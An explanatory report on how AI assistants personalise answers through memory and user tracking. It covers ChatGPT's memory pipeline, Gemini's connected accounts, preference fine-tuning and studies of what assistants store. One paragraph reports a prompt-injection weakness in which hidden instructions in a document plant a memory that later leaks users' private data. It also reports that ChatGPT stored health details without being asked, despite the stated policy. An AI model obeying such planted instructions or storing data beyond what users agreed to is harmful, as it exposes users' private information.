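# Personalised AI assistants and user tracking: does knowing the user improve the answers, and when is opt-in a real choice?

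## What does it mean for an AI assistant to be personalised by tracking?

AI assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude, are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks through conversation. Personalisation means using information about a user to change the assistant's answers to that user. Much of this information comes from user tracking, which is the recording of a user's behaviour over time, in the assistant (chats, clicks, ratings) or outside it (browsing, email, purchases, location, sensor data).

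Suppose someone asks an assistant to suggest something for dinner. Without information about the user, it can only offer something that suits a lot of people, perhaps roast chicken or salmon with asparagus. Both suggestions are useless to a vegetarian with very little money left this week. An assistant that already has those two facts can suggest a chickpea curry immediately. Otherwise, the user has to type them in or reject the first suggestion before getting a suitable one.

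Meta and OpenAI both use diet to illustrate personalisation. Meta's *Building Toward a Smarter, More Personalized Assistant* (2025) describes a user who asks for breakfast ideas, gets an omelette and replies that they are vegan. Meta AI can then use that fact in later recipes. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, an account of a new memory system for ChatGPT, describes a test of whether a vegetarian who asks for help with meals gets vegetarian dishes. But diet is a favourable case, because it rarely changes, it bears directly on the request, and anyone can see when the answer gets it wrong.

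OpenAI also gives a harder example, in which an underwater photographer asks what equipment is needed for automatic flash. Without memory, ChatGPT produced a long general checklist and left the user to work out which parts fit together. When it remembered the user's camera, housing and two flash models, it named a specific trigger and warned that probably no single trigger would work fully with both flashes. OpenAI picked this comparison to show the feature at its best, so it is weak evidence about the average request, but it does show that a gain could come from remembering what equipment the user has.

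### The argument for tracking

The case for letting an assistant track its users has four premises:

1. Users differ, so the best answer to a request depends on who makes it.
2. A user's history reveals how that user differs from others.
3. A model that receives this history answers better than the same model without it.
4. The gain in the answers outweighs the loss of privacy.

If all four premises hold, the user is right to accept the tracking. Experiments can test the premises about users, their history and the model's answers, though the results may vary by type of request. The premise about privacy is only partly empirical. Researchers can measure the gain, count leaks and ask people what they would accept in exchange for their data, but how much weight privacy deserves is a value judgement, and people who agree on every measurement may still disagree about it.

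Each premise can fail while the others hold. People hardly differ in what they need from a currency conversion. A history can also mislead. *Gemini introduces Personal Intelligence* (Woodward, 2026), Google's announcement of a feature that draws on a user's other Google accounts, gives the example of a user with hundreds of photos taken at a golf course. Gemini might treat the user as a golf lover, when the user goes there to watch a son play. A model can also apply correct facts where they do not help and make the answer worse, which is called over-personalisation. When OpenAI widened ChatGPT's memory in 2025, the technology news site VentureBeat quoted the Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, who expected many people to love the feature but would not turn it on himself. He did not want an assistant he used for work to bring up personal details or subtly change its answers because of past conversations.

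A fair test of the third premise must compare using a record of past behaviour with making a request that already includes the relevant facts, as well as with making a bare one. The vegetarian can type "cheap and vegetarian" in two seconds, so the record saves only a few words on a dinner suggestion. It saves more when the user does not have the facts to hand. Woodward describes standing in a tyre shop without knowing the van's number plate or exact trim. Gemini found the plate in a photo and helped identify the trim from Gmail. Tracking may matter most for details like these, and for preferences that users would not think to mention.

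### Where the data comes from

A user's dinner preferences could reach an assistant by at least five routes.

| Source of data | How it might point to a cheap vegetarian dinner |
|---|---|
| What the user states | The user writes "I'm vegetarian" in the settings |
| What the chats contain | The user has asked for lentil recipes and for help with an overdraft |
| How the user reacts | The user gives a steak recipe a thumbs-down |
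| Connected data | The user's email holds receipts from a discount supermarket |
| Tracking outside the assistant | The user watches vegetarian cooking videos on the provider's social network |

The simplest source for personalisation is what users say about themselves. Citron (2025), in *Gemini gets personal, with tailored help from your Google apps*, notes that users could already give Gemini details such as dietary restrictions. Personalisation is active when it uses what users deliberately state or rate, and passive when it uses what the system infers without asking. Past chats supply much of the material for passive personalisation. OpenAI counts living near San Francisco as an implicit preference, since it makes local suggestions relevant even if the user never asked for them. An assistant's memory is the information it carries from one conversation to the next. A user profile is a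 summary, written by the user or the system, that the model receives with each request.

A company can use ratings and clicks to adjust one user's answers or to improve the assistant for everyone. Woodward asks users to give over-personalised answers a thumbs-down for the second purpose, so that Google can improve the feature.

Connected data comes from other accounts or devices that the user allows the assistant to read, such as email, a calendar or a wearable. This data can be intimate. For example, since January 2026 Claude has been able to analyse health and fitness data, including sleep, from the phones of paying US users, according to Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026).

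An assistant can also use data tracked elsewhere, even if the user never connected that data to the assistant. In Meta's example, a user asks for a family outing and Meta AI suggests a country music show and a brunch spot. It draws on the home location in the user's Facebook profile, short videos the user recently watched, and a stored memory of a partner and two young children. Only the memory comes from talking to the assistant.

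Search history falls between the two categories. Google recorded the searches for its search engine, and the user later lets the assistant read them. Google's *New Gemini app features, available to try at no cost* gives the example of restaurant recommendations that refer to the user's recent food-related searches. Most of the direct evidence on whether personalisation works concerns memory of past chats. There is much less evidence on connected data and outside tracking, and a good result for memory does not show that they work too.

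### What the data is for

The same data can be used to personalise the user's answers, train models and sell advertising. This training is a form of pooled learning, which uses data from many users to improve one model for everybody.

Over several months, the vegetarian in the earlier example has told the assistant about the diet, about being short of money and, while explaining the money, about a depression that ended in the loss of a job. The user is glad to have the diet and budget shape dinner suggestions, but does not want the conversation about depression to train a model that strangers will use, or lenders to aim advertisements at people who are short of money. These preferences are consistent, because the user gets better dinner suggestions from personalisation and little or nothing from the other two uses.

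Providers separate these purposes to different degrees. When OpenAI introduced memory in *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), it told users that it might use their memories to improve its models for everyone, and gave them a separate setting to prevent this. Woodward writes that Gemini does not train directly on a user's Gmail inbox or photo library. Google does train on prompts and responses, after taking steps to filter or obscure personal data. If a response quotes a number plate from a user's photo, the user's protection therefore depends on how well Google filters or obscures it.

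Advertising has been more contentious. EPIC (2025), a US privacy campaign group, complained in a letter that Meta launched generative AI features in September 2023 but did not disclose until October 1, 2025 that it would use conversations with its AI to personalise content and advertisements. EPIC opposes the practice and wants the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection regulator, to oversee a risk assessment of it. It argues that chats are far more sensitive than ordinary behavioural data because they may reveal relationships, mental health concerns and political views. Sattelberg (2026), in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data*, reported that Google would target ads using this data for users who enable Personal Intelligence, the feature Woodward had announced. If that report is right, users who enable the feature to get better answers also agree to targeted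 advertising, unless another setting separates the two.

### How assistants came to remember

Personalisation is older than chatbots. Online shops were recommending goods based on customers' purchase histories by the late 1990s, and search engines began using people's past searches to rank results in the 2000s. In January 2025, Meta presented its assistant's new features as an extension of the recommendations it already made on Facebook and Instagram.

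ChatGPT's memory began as a list of notes called "saved memories". OpenAI started testing it with a small share of users on February 13, 2024, dates the launch to April, and had extended it to free, paying and business users by September. Saved memories relied on strong cues, such as an instruction to remember a trip to Singapore in July, and they went stale once the trip was over. On April 10, 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT also draw on all of a user's past conversations, at first for paying subscribers. MacRumors' *ChatGPT Gets Better at Remembering Info About You With Memory Improvements* noted that the change did not reach the EU, the UK, Switzerland, Norway, Iceland or Liechtenstein. Free users got a lighter version in June. The April 2025 change introduced the first version of "dreaming", OpenAI's name for a background process that goes through past chats and picks out what to remember. OpenAI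 later released a more capable version, which Thurrott's *OpenAI Is Improving How ChatGPT’s Memory Works* dates to June 2026. It revises memories over time, so a planned trip becomes a past one.

Other companies introduced similar features at about the same time. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Unveils New AI Features to Personalize Copilot Experience* (2025) reported in early April 2025 that Microsoft's assistant would store details such as favourite foods and upcoming events. Within two weeks, Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, gained a memory feature, according to The Decoder's *xAI adds memory feature to Grok chatbot for personalized responses*. In August, Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features* announced that Gemini could learn a user's preferences from past chats. 9to5Google's *Gemini app rolling out ‘Temporary Chat’ and ‘personal context’* (2025)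 covered the release on August 13.

In September the French company Mistral added memory to its assistant, Le Chat. In *Make Memory work for you* (2025), Mistral promised that users could export their memories and import others from elsewhere. This is an example of portability, the ability to move one's data or profile from one provider to another. Anthropic introduced memory for workplaces the same month, in *Bringing memory to teams at work*, and extended it to individual subscribers in October and free users in March 2026.

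Google has gone furthest in connecting accounts. In March 2025 it offered an experimental version of Gemini that could consult a user's search history, with permission. On January 14, 2026 it launched Personal Intelligence, which links Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search, for paying US subscribers. It later made the feature free for all US users, according to Google's *Find out what's new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026). Google has since extended it to most of the world, though its *Personal Intelligence* page lists the European Economic Area, Switzerland, the UK and Nigeria as excluded.

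By October the feature was in cars, where it offered directions to appointments and restaurant suggestions that matched the driver's preferences (Priyadarshini, *Google is making Gemini smarter behind the wheel*, 2026). In November Google gave users a summary of what Gemini had stored from their conversations (Davies, *Google is upgrading Gemini with Memory summary*, 2026). Later that month Stein's *A more tailored Google Search that’s uniquely yours* (2026) invited users to connect Google Wallet, their Drive documents and the Gemini app to the AI mode of Google Search. Newsroom America's *Google Search Now Connects to Wallet, Drive and Gemini for Personalised Answers* (2026) adds that the search engine can read financial accounts linked through Wallet but cannot move money, and that users can correct it with a sentence such as "I'm no longer a vegetarian."

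### Opt-in, opt-out and default

A default is the setting that applies to a user who does nothing. Under opt-in, the provider collects nothing until the user says yes, while under opt-out it collects until the user says no. Google switched on Gemini's use of past chats by default in August 2025, which is opt-out, and left the connection to Gmail and Photos off by default in January 2026, which is opt-in.

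One feature can combine opt-in and opt-out. Since August 2026, according to Anthropic, Claude's memory has been on by default for individual users, who can opt out, and off by default for organisations on its business plans. The memory leaves out sensitive topics, such as health or beliefs, unless the user opts in.

Announcements and news reports do not always follow these definitions. 9to5Google described Gemini's use of past chats as something the user enables, although Google had already turned it on. In *Your AI Companion*, Microsoft promises that Copilot will remember conversations "with your permission" and also that users can "opt out entirely". These phrases suggest opt-in and opt-out respectively, and neither makes clear whether Copilot remembers the conversations of a user who never opens the settings.

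Connected data complicates the definition of opt-in because the provider may already hold the data when it asks for consent. Woodward presents this as an advantage of Personal Intelligence, since the user's emails and photos are already at Google and don't have to be sent anywhere new. Opting in therefore permits a new use of data Google already holds, while declining keeps Gemini from using the data this way but does not remove it from Google.

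## How does an assistant turn a user's history into a different answer?

A company with permission to use someone's data can change its assistant's answers in two main ways. It can add information about the user to the prompt, the text a model receives before it answers, or it can train the model on the user's ratings of earlier answers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) notes that assistants on the market typically use the prompt. ChatGPT's memory works this way, and it is a good example to examine because OpenAI has described the system and users have given researchers copies of what it stored.

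### From a chat to a new answer

An assistant turns a chat into a personalised answer in six steps. It records the chat, extracts facts from it, stores them, retrieves the ones relevant to a new request, places them in the prompt and generates an answer. Suppose a user writes to ChatGPT in May 2026, "I am going to Singapore in July."

ChatGPT records this message with the rest of the conversation. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026) describes the files that users can obtain from OpenAI, which also give the time of each message and the model that answered it. The system needs the message's date to interpret "July" as July 2026.

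The next step is extraction, which the model did during the conversation in the saved-memories system that OpenAI launched in 2024. ChatGPT has a tool called "bio" that adds, changes and deletes memories. To save a memory, the model sends the tool a short note in its own words, such as "User is travelling to Singapore in July". Most messages produce no note. Dash and colleagues examined 1,058 conversations that had each produced at least one memory, and found that about 9% of the user messages (2,050 of 22,971) led to an entry.

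A short note can leave out something important. If the user had written "I am going to Singapore in July unless my boss cancels", the system might record the trip but not the condition. Dash and colleagues judged 84% of the entries to be directly grounded in the context the user had given, so about one in six were not.

The note is then stored separately from the chats. OpenAI explained in 2024 that memories are not linked to specific conversations. The trip can therefore affect a chat about something else, and deleting the original chat does not delete the memory. By 2026 the same fact could be in several places, which OpenAI lists as the memory summary, saved memories, regular and archived chats, uploaded files and connected apps. Our traveller's trip might appear in a note, the chat where it first came up, a PDF itinerary and a flight confirmation in a connected email account.

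When the user makes a new request, the system needs to find the relevant memories. If there are only a few memories, it can put them all in the prompt. If there are many, a common technique is to convert the request and each memory into a vector (a list of numbers that represents meaning) and retrieve the memories whose vectors are most similar to the request's. This works well for a request about Singapore, but less well for "Help me find something for take-out tonight", which doesn't mention a city even though the user's city is the most useful fact.

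How ChatGPT chooses which memories to retrieve is not public. The user chiemi_baba asked about this on OpenAI's forum in *How Does ChatGPT Decide Which Memories to Retrieve?*, and the reply only pointed to OpenAI's general guidance, which includes a warning that ChatGPT does not remember every detail of past chats.

The selected memories go into the system prompt, a block of text that the provider places ahead of the user's message. Tech Times' *ChatGPT Memory Dreaming Update* (2026) reports that every new ChatGPT conversation starts with this information already in place. The model draws an answer *y* from the distribution π(*y* | *s*, *m*, *x*), where *s* is the provider's instructions, *m* the memories and *x* the request. Memory changes *m* but not the model π, so two people who ask the same question can get different answers from the same model.

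In November 2025, the security company Tenable documented a weakness in this design. According to Tech Times, an attacker can hide instructions in a document or web page that cause ChatGPT to save a new memory. The attacker's text then enters the user's later conversations through the system prompt, and the attacker can use it to leak private data from them.

The last step is to generate the answer, and a demonstration by OpenAI shows how much memories can change it. OpenAI asked ChatGPT for help with a work trip to Singapore in July with a few free days at the end. Without memory, ChatGPT suggested Marina Bay, Chinatown, Little India, food halls and perhaps a cocktail bar. With memory, it set aside a day for a bird park and a night safari, advised against cramped restaurants and treated good air conditioning as essential in a hotel. The improvement came from remembered preferences for wildlife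 photography, cool rooms and quiet dinners. ChatGPT had also stored the trip itself, but this added nothing because the request already gave the destination and month. That memory would help with a request that didn't mention the trip, such as "What clothes should I buy for next month?"

By August the note is out of date, even though every step worked correctly. OpenAI gives the example of a user who had once asked for a dinner recommendation in Singapore and later, at home in California, wanted take-out that was still open. ChatGPT replied that it was 5:19 on Sunday morning in Singapore and recommended McDonald's delivery and several all-night restaurants there. A user would notice this mistake immediately, but other stale facts are harder to spot, such as an old budget or a former job that affects the advice without appearing in it.

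### Dreaming and its three tests

OpenAI's remedy is a background process called dreaming, which combines many conversations into an overall account of the user, whereas saved memories came from one conversation at a time. The 2025 version supplemented saved memories because OpenAI did not consider it good enough to work alone. The June 2026 version, Dreaming V3, can work without them. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes its output as a prose profile with categories such as work, hobbies and travel, rather than a list of separate facts.

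An assistant that combines a user's conversations can resolve contradictions between them. Thurrott (2026) quotes OpenAI's example of two saved memories, "I'm training for a marathon" and "I sprained my ankle". Each was true when the user wrote it, but an assistant that stores them separately may keep recommending long runs. If it compares the memories and their dates, it can infer that the training has probably stopped.

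In OpenAI's example, dreaming later changes "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". But if the user cancelled the trip without telling ChatGPT, a rewrite based only on the date would record a trip that never happened.

Reading through so many chats takes a lot of computing power. OpenAI reports that it cut the computing power needed to serve free users about fivefold, which made it practical to offer them the feature. OpenAI has not published how it did this, according to Tech Times.

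OpenAI tested the 2024, 2025 and 2026 memory systems of paying users in three ways:

- **Recall:** The request can only be answered well with a fact about the user, such as which camera they own. ChatGPT passes if it uses the fact correctly.
- **Following preferences:** The user has expressed a preference or constraint in the past. ChatGPT passes if its answer respects this, as when a vegetarian gets vegetarian meals.
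- **Staying current:** The right answer depends on how much time has passed. ChatGPT passes if it takes account of this, for example by recognising that a trip is over.

Most of the scores come from The Decoder, and the 2025 score for preferences comes from Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* (2026). The Decoder reports scores for the test of staying current only from 2025.

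| Test | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first version of dreaming | 2026: Dreaming V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | – | 52.2% | 75.1% |

Recall has doubled since 2024, and the failure rate for staying current fell by almost half in a year. But the 2026 system still fails about one recall test in six and more than one preference test in four, which is too often for someone with a nut allergy to rely on it when asking for a recipe. In *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, OpenAI advises using saved memories for anything that ChatGPT should always keep in mind.

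All three tests measure whether ChatGPT uses its memory correctly, not whether users are better off. In the tests OpenAI describes, the memory is relevant to the request, so no score would fall if ChatGPT mentioned a user's vegetarian diet while fixing a spreadsheet. The tests also compare one memory system with another, rather than with a user who types "I'm vegetarian", so they don't measure how much effort the memory saved. A pass counts the same whether the remembered fact saved the user ten seconds of typing or stopped them from buying the wrong camera equipment.

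### Training on a user's ratings

A company can also personalise answers by changing the model π itself. Suppose the traveller rates the shorter of two Singapore itineraries higher. One such rating is weak evidence of a preference, but many may show that the traveller likes short answers, even if they have never said so. This is active personalisation because the user deliberately rates the answers.

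Kirk and colleagues tried this method with data from PRISM, a study in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to AI models in 2023. Each person wrote a request, rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and continued the conversation with the model they had rated highest. This produced 68,371 ratings across 8,011 conversations. The researchers used the ratings to fine-tune (train further) a small Meta model, Llama 3.1 8B.

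Each training example consists of a request *x*, an answer *y*₁ that the user preferred, an answer *y*₂ that the user liked less, and an identifier *u* for the user. The training method is personalised direct preference optimisation, or P-DPO, which a team that included Liu had proposed in 2024. It minimises the following quantity:

$$
-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_1,y_2,u)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\alpha\log\sigma\big(M(u)\big)+(1-\alpha)\log\sigma\big(M(u_0)\big)\Big]
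$$

where

$$
M(u)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_P(y_1\mid x,u)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_P(y_2\mid x,u)}{\pi_{SFT}(y_2\mid x)}
$$

The terms have the following meanings:

- π<sub>SFT</sub>(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the original model gives answer *y* to request *x*.
- π<sub>P</sub>(*y* | *x*, *u*) is the probability that the personalised model gives the same answer when the request comes from user *u*.
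- *M*(*u*) is the margin. It is positive if training has raised the probability of the preferred answer, relative to the original model, by a larger factor than that of the other answer.
- σ is the logistic function, σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−*z*</sup>). It turns the margin into a number between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that the user prefers *y*₁ to *y*₂.
- β is a positive number that controls how far the personalised model moves from the original.
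- *u*₀ is a generic user, whom the model uses for anyone it has no ratings from.
- α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much weight training gives to the actual user, as opposed to the generic one.
- 𝔼 is the average over all the examples in the dataset 𝒟.

Before training, both models give the same probabilities, so the margin is 0 and σ is 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the short itinerary for this user and halves that of the long one, then with β at 1 the margin is log 2 − log ½, or about 1.39, and σ rises to 0.8. The example's contribution to the user's part of the loss, before weighting by α, falls from 0.69 to 0.22. With β at 0.5, the same change raises σ only to 0.67, so the model's probabilities have to move further from the original's to fit the user's rating equally well.

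The weight α addresses the problem that new users have not rated anything yet. If α were 1, training would fit only the identified users, and the model would never learn what to do for a new one. If α were 0, every rating would go towards the generic user, which is essentially pooled learning. Values in between train the model for both identified and generic users.

The model also needs a way to take in the identifier *u*. A language model converts each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a vector before processing it. P-DPO adds a few vectors, called soft tokens, before the request. Training sets their values directly, so they do not correspond to any words. Kirk and colleagues used ten soft tokens for each user, which together form the user embedding.

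The method does not learn every embedding from scratch. User *i* has the embedding

$$
e_i=V\cdot w_i
$$

where *V* is a bank of *K* components that all users share, and *w<sub>i</sub>* is a list of *K* weights that belong to user *i*. Each component is itself a set of ten vectors. One component might roughly correspond to bluntness and another to a liking for examples, although in practice the components need not have such clear meanings. The traveller's embedding is then a particular mixture of them. Sharing the components means that ratings from thousands of conversations help to shape them, and the traveller's own ratings mainly have to settle the mixture.

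Ten soft tokens take up much less of the prompt than a written description of the user. Kirk and colleagues compared them with two text profiles. The first contained only demographic facts, such as age, gender and employment, and took 175 tokens on average. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote the second from the person's demographics, stated preferences, past conversations and ratings, and it took 581.

These figures leave out training, which a text profile does not need. The ten tokens also do not account for everything the model learned, because P-DPO changes the weights of the whole model at the same time. People in the experiment preferred the fine-tuned model to the text profiles, though training on everyone's pooled ratings achieved most of the gain. Kirk and colleagues suggest that pooled training can tailor answers to some extent even without information about the user, because different kinds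 of requests tend to come from people with different preferences. For instance, if most people who ask for help with revision like worked examples, the model can learn to provide them whenever someone asks about an exam.

Besides cost, the methods differ in the kinds of information they suit. Text works better than ratings for a fact such as a user's trip to Singapore in July, which the model needs to have at once and update when the trip is over. Ratings are more useful for tastes that people find hard to put into words. Users can also read and correct a text entry such as "prefers short answers", which they can't do with ten vectors.

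### What ChatGPT has stored about its users

The pipeline's effect on privacy depends on what the system extracts. Two collections of donated data show what ChatGPT kept from past chats, but they don't cover connected data or tracking outside the assistant.

Dash and colleagues studied 80 regular ChatGPT users, mostly from Europe and the United States, recruited through the research platform Prolific. Each had at least 100 conversations and 90 days of active use. The participants requested their data from OpenAI under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, and donated it to the researchers. The data from 65 participants included memories, 2,050 entries in total.

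ChatGPT created 96% of these entries without an explicit request, using facts the users had supplied themselves. The researchers searched the users' messages for phrases such as "remember" and "add to memory", and traced only 84 entries to such requests. This is hard to reconcile with an OpenAI help page that describes saved memories as details users have explicitly asked ChatGPT to remember. But according to other OpenAI documentation, ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, so Dash and colleagues do not accuse the company of breaking its policy on this point.

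The researchers then used GPT-4o to label the contents. It labelled 28% of the entries as containing personal data, as the GDPR defines it, and 7% as containing data in the special categories that the law protects more strictly, such as health and religion. Among the participants, 35% had health information in their memories, although OpenAI's stated policy was that ChatGPT would not store such information unless the user asked. Psychological information appeared in 52% of the entries. One example recorded a named user's fear of failure, especially over major career decisions.

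Results from a larger collection are less worrying. In *What does ChatGPT remember about you?*, Garimella analysed 12,112 memories from 766 users and found that about 65% held nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a fact about how the user works. Typical entries recorded that someone was learning Mandarin or wanted concise replies with bullet points. Like Dash and colleagues, Garimella found that ChatGPT writes almost all memories by itself (99.4%).

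| | Dash and colleagues | Garimella |
|---|---|---|
| Users with at least one memory | 65 | 766 |
| Memories | 2,050 | 12,112 |
| Average per user with a memory | about 32 | about 16 |
| Written without an explicit request | 96% | 99.4% |
| Main finding on content | 28% contain personal data, 52% psychological information | about 65% are mundane |

Much of the difference between the two studies comes from their categories. Dash and colleagues divide psychological information into seven types, including emotions, beliefs, desires (which cover preferences) and intentions (which cover commitments to a plan). Under these definitions, "User wants concise replies" and "User is travelling to Singapore in July" could both count as psychological, though Garimella would probably call both mundane. So 52% of a list could be psychological while 65% of the same list is mundane. The results for personal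 data are closer than the headline figures suggest, since Garimella's figure leaves about 35% of entries that go beyond the mundane, and Dash and colleagues found personal data in 28%.

The samples differ too. Dash and colleagues required participants to have a substantial history with ChatGPT, and these participants had about twice as many memories each as Garimella's users. Garimella's users came from a wider range of countries, including India, Brazil and Pakistan. People who use an assistant more may tell it more about their private lives, although neither analysis tested this.

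Some of the gap may also be error, because both analyses used language models to label the entries. When Dash and colleagues had two people check 100 entries, the two agreed with each other 88% of the time, but GPT-4o agreed with them only 74% of the time on average. Garimella used the newer GPT-5 and presented the work as a quick first pass that might not be fully correct. A difference of a few percentage points between the two collections therefore means little.

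Even if most entries are harmless, many users may still have a sensitive one. Dash and colleagues found special-category information in only 7% of entries, but 54% of participants had at least one such entry. Garimella placed only 84 entries, or 0.7%, in the most sensitive group, but these included lists of psychiatric drugs with doses. Two other entries contained working credentials, one of them a database password that a student pasted in for homework help. For more than one in four users, ChatGPT had also stored identifying information about other people, such as children's names and spouses' employers. Those other people had not agreed to this and probably didn't know about it.

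Facts that reveal little alone can also identify someone when combined. In Garimella's example, three entries record that a user is from Berlin, is a senior data engineer at SAP, and has a wife called Maria who is expecting their second child. Together, these would probably be enough to find the person on LinkedIn. Among the 577 users with at least three memories, GPT-5 rated the risk of identification as medium for 83% and high for 2.3%. Both collections consist of short, separate notes, so Garimella had to combine each user's entries to estimate this risk. Dreaming now writes a prose profile that combines them automatically.

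## Why should knowing the user help, and how much has it helped search, shopping and video?

Information about a user is useful only if it leads to a better answer. Decision theorists measure this with the value of information, which is the average result of choosing with the information minus the average result without it. By this measure, a good user history can be worth less than asking the user a short question, and a poor history can be worth nothing.

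### A worked example

Suppose many people ask an assistant how to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet. Of these, 70% use Excel and 30% use Google Sheets, and the steps differ. An answer for the right program is worth 1 to the user, while one for the wrong program is worth 0.2 because the user may still pick up the general idea.

An assistant that knows nothing about the user should assume Excel. Its answers are then worth 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.76 on average. If it always knew which program the user had, they would be worth 1, so tracking can add at most 0.24 per answer on average.

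In practice the assistant has to guess the program from something like past chats. If its guess is right for a share *q* of both Excel and Sheets users, following the guess gives an average value of

$$
V(q)=q\times 1+(1-q)\times 0.2=0.2+0.8q
$$

At 80% accuracy this is 0.84, a gain of 0.08. At 65% it is 0.72, which is worse than ignoring the guess. Among 1,000 users, an assistant with 65% accuracy correctly identifies 195 of the 300 Sheets users but mistakes 245 of the 700 Excel users for Sheets users, so most of the people it treats as Sheets users actually use Excel. A guess is worth following only if it is right more than 70% of the time, which is how often assuming Excel would be right.

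A language model may use the weaker guess if it is in the prompt, whereas a perfect decision-maker would ignore it and lose nothing by having it.

The assistant can also ask, "Excel or Google Sheets?" If answering costs the user 0.05 in time and annoyance, the result is worth 0.95.

| What the assistant does | Average value of the answer |
|---|---|
| Follows a guess that is right 65% of the time | 0.72 |
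| Always assumes Excel | 0.76 |
| Follows a guess that is right 80% of the time | 0.84 |
| Asks the user, at a cost of 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Already knows the program | 1.00 |

For a single request, asking is much better than making the better guess. But if the same person has 20 spreadsheet questions a year, asking every time reduces the total value by 20 × 0.05 = 1, the value of one good answer. Asking once and remembering the reply reduces it by only 0.05. Most of this saving comes from remembering one fact that the user stated, which doesn't require tracking their behaviour.

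Inferring the fact from behaviour is better than asking every time if the inference is right more than 93.75% of the time, since 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9375 = 0.95. The same threshold applies to a remembered fact, so the assistant should ask again once the chance that the user has switched programs exceeds 6.25%.

Tracking does better when a question takes effort to answer. Many people don't know which version of Excel they have and would need to look it up. If that effort counts for more than 0.16, even a guess that is right 80% of the time is better than a question. In the tyre shop, for example, the driver did not remember the number plate, and Google's Gemini found it.

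History can also help an assistant decide when to ask. Suppose asking a question lowers the score by 0.1, and the assistant's guess from history is right 80% of the time. When it guesses Excel, it is right for 560 of 620 users, so it can answer without asking. When it guesses Sheets, it is right for only 240 of 380, so it should ask first. This policy averages a score of 0.914, compared with 0.90 for always asking and 0.84 for never asking.

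These figures don't include the loss of privacy. A user who values the lost privacy at more than 0.08 per answer should refuse to let the assistant follow the 80% guess, even though the answers would improve.

### Why more data usually adds less

Suppose the assistant has several clues about the user's program, each right 80% of the time, with independent errors. The first clue raises the value of the best policy by 0.08 to 0.84, the second by about 0.05 to 0.89, and the third by less than 0.03 to 0.92. Real clues often overlap, so later ones add even less. For example, someone's emails about Google Sheets add little if their chats already mention it.

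Weak clues, however, can be worth more together than separately. One clue that is right 65% of the time is worthless here, but two independent ones raise the answer's value to 0.79, because the assistant can switch to Sheets only when both point to it. Economists call two sources of information complements if each is worth more when the other is available, and substitutes if each is worth less. Each extra clue can therefore add more than the last at first, but the gains must eventually shrink because the answer cannot be worth more than 1.

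When a request is clear, the assistant can get much of the possible gain without looking at any history. Suppose the user mentions a menu that makes Excel 95% likely. An answer that assumes Excel is now worth 0.96, so perfect knowledge can add only 0.04. The guess that was right 80% of the time is now useless, and even asking the user would lose more value than it could add. If the user writes "in Google Sheets", history can add nothing on this point.

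### Recommendations, where the user asks for nothing

By this reasoning, personal data should matter most on the home page of a shop or a streaming service, where the user has not yet typed anything. Sun and colleagues (2023), in *The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce*, tested this on 555,800 customers of the Chinese shopping platform Alibaba on an ordinary day in summer 2019. For a random half of them, the recommendation algorithm could use only data about products and sellers, not the customers' demographics or past browsing, clicks and purchases.

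The share of recommended products that customers clicked fell from 4.5% to 1.1%. Without personal data, the algorithm mostly offered bestsellers. CKGSB (2024), the Chinese business school where Sun teaches, reports that the number of different products the algorithm recommended fell from 4 million to about 280,000, and that 1,000 products filled 90% of the slots. Small and medium-sized sellers lost 90% of their sales from recommendations, compared with 79% for leading sellers.

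*The Value of Personal Data in Internet Commerce* (2023), a summary of the experiment by the USC Marshall business school, reports an 81% decline in purchases, but that figure covers only purchases that came through the home page recommendations. *How Recommendation Affects Customer Search* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the same customers spent 6.4% more through the search bar, which offset 52.8% of the spending lost from recommendations.

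Customers without the change also spent far more through search than through recommendations. Average spending through recommendations fell by 1.106, from 1.363 to 0.257, while spending through search rose by 0.584. If that rise was 6.4%, customers without the change spent about 9.1 through search. Total spending through the two channels therefore fell by only about 5%.

Customers made up for the missing data by searching more in the category they had clicked on most in the previous month. They looked at about 10% more products there through search and typed longer queries. Someone who might have scrolled to a red T-shirt with flowers, for example, now had to describe it. In categories that interested them less, losing recommendations did not make them search more. The experiment lasted one day, so it does not show how the platform or its customers would have adapted over months.

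Netflix provides a second estimate for a whole product. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, used the viewing records of about 2 million US users over 35 days in early 2025. Most of the team worked for Netflix. They modelled how attractive title *j* is to user *i* on day *t* as

$$
u_{ijt}=A_{it}\cdot B_j+\beta_j R_{ijt}+\varepsilon_{ijt}
$$

Here *A<sub>it</sub>* is a list of numbers representing the user's tastes, which the model calculates from everything the user has watched so far. *B<sub>j</sub>* represents the title's characteristics. *R<sub>ijt</sub>* is 1 if Netflix recommends the title to the user that day and 0 otherwise, *β<sub>j</sub>* is the boost from a recommendation, and *ε<sub>ijt</sub>* represents chance. In the full model, the boost varies by part of the page.

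Netflix recommends titles to people who would probably like them anyway, so it is hard to tell how much the recommendations themselves affect viewing. But its system varies recommendations partly at random, so similar users see different titles. The researchers used these differences to separate the effect of recommending from users' tastes. They checked their model against a five-week experiment that made some categories more prominent, with about a million users in each group. The predicted and actual shifts in viewing had a correlation of 0.86.

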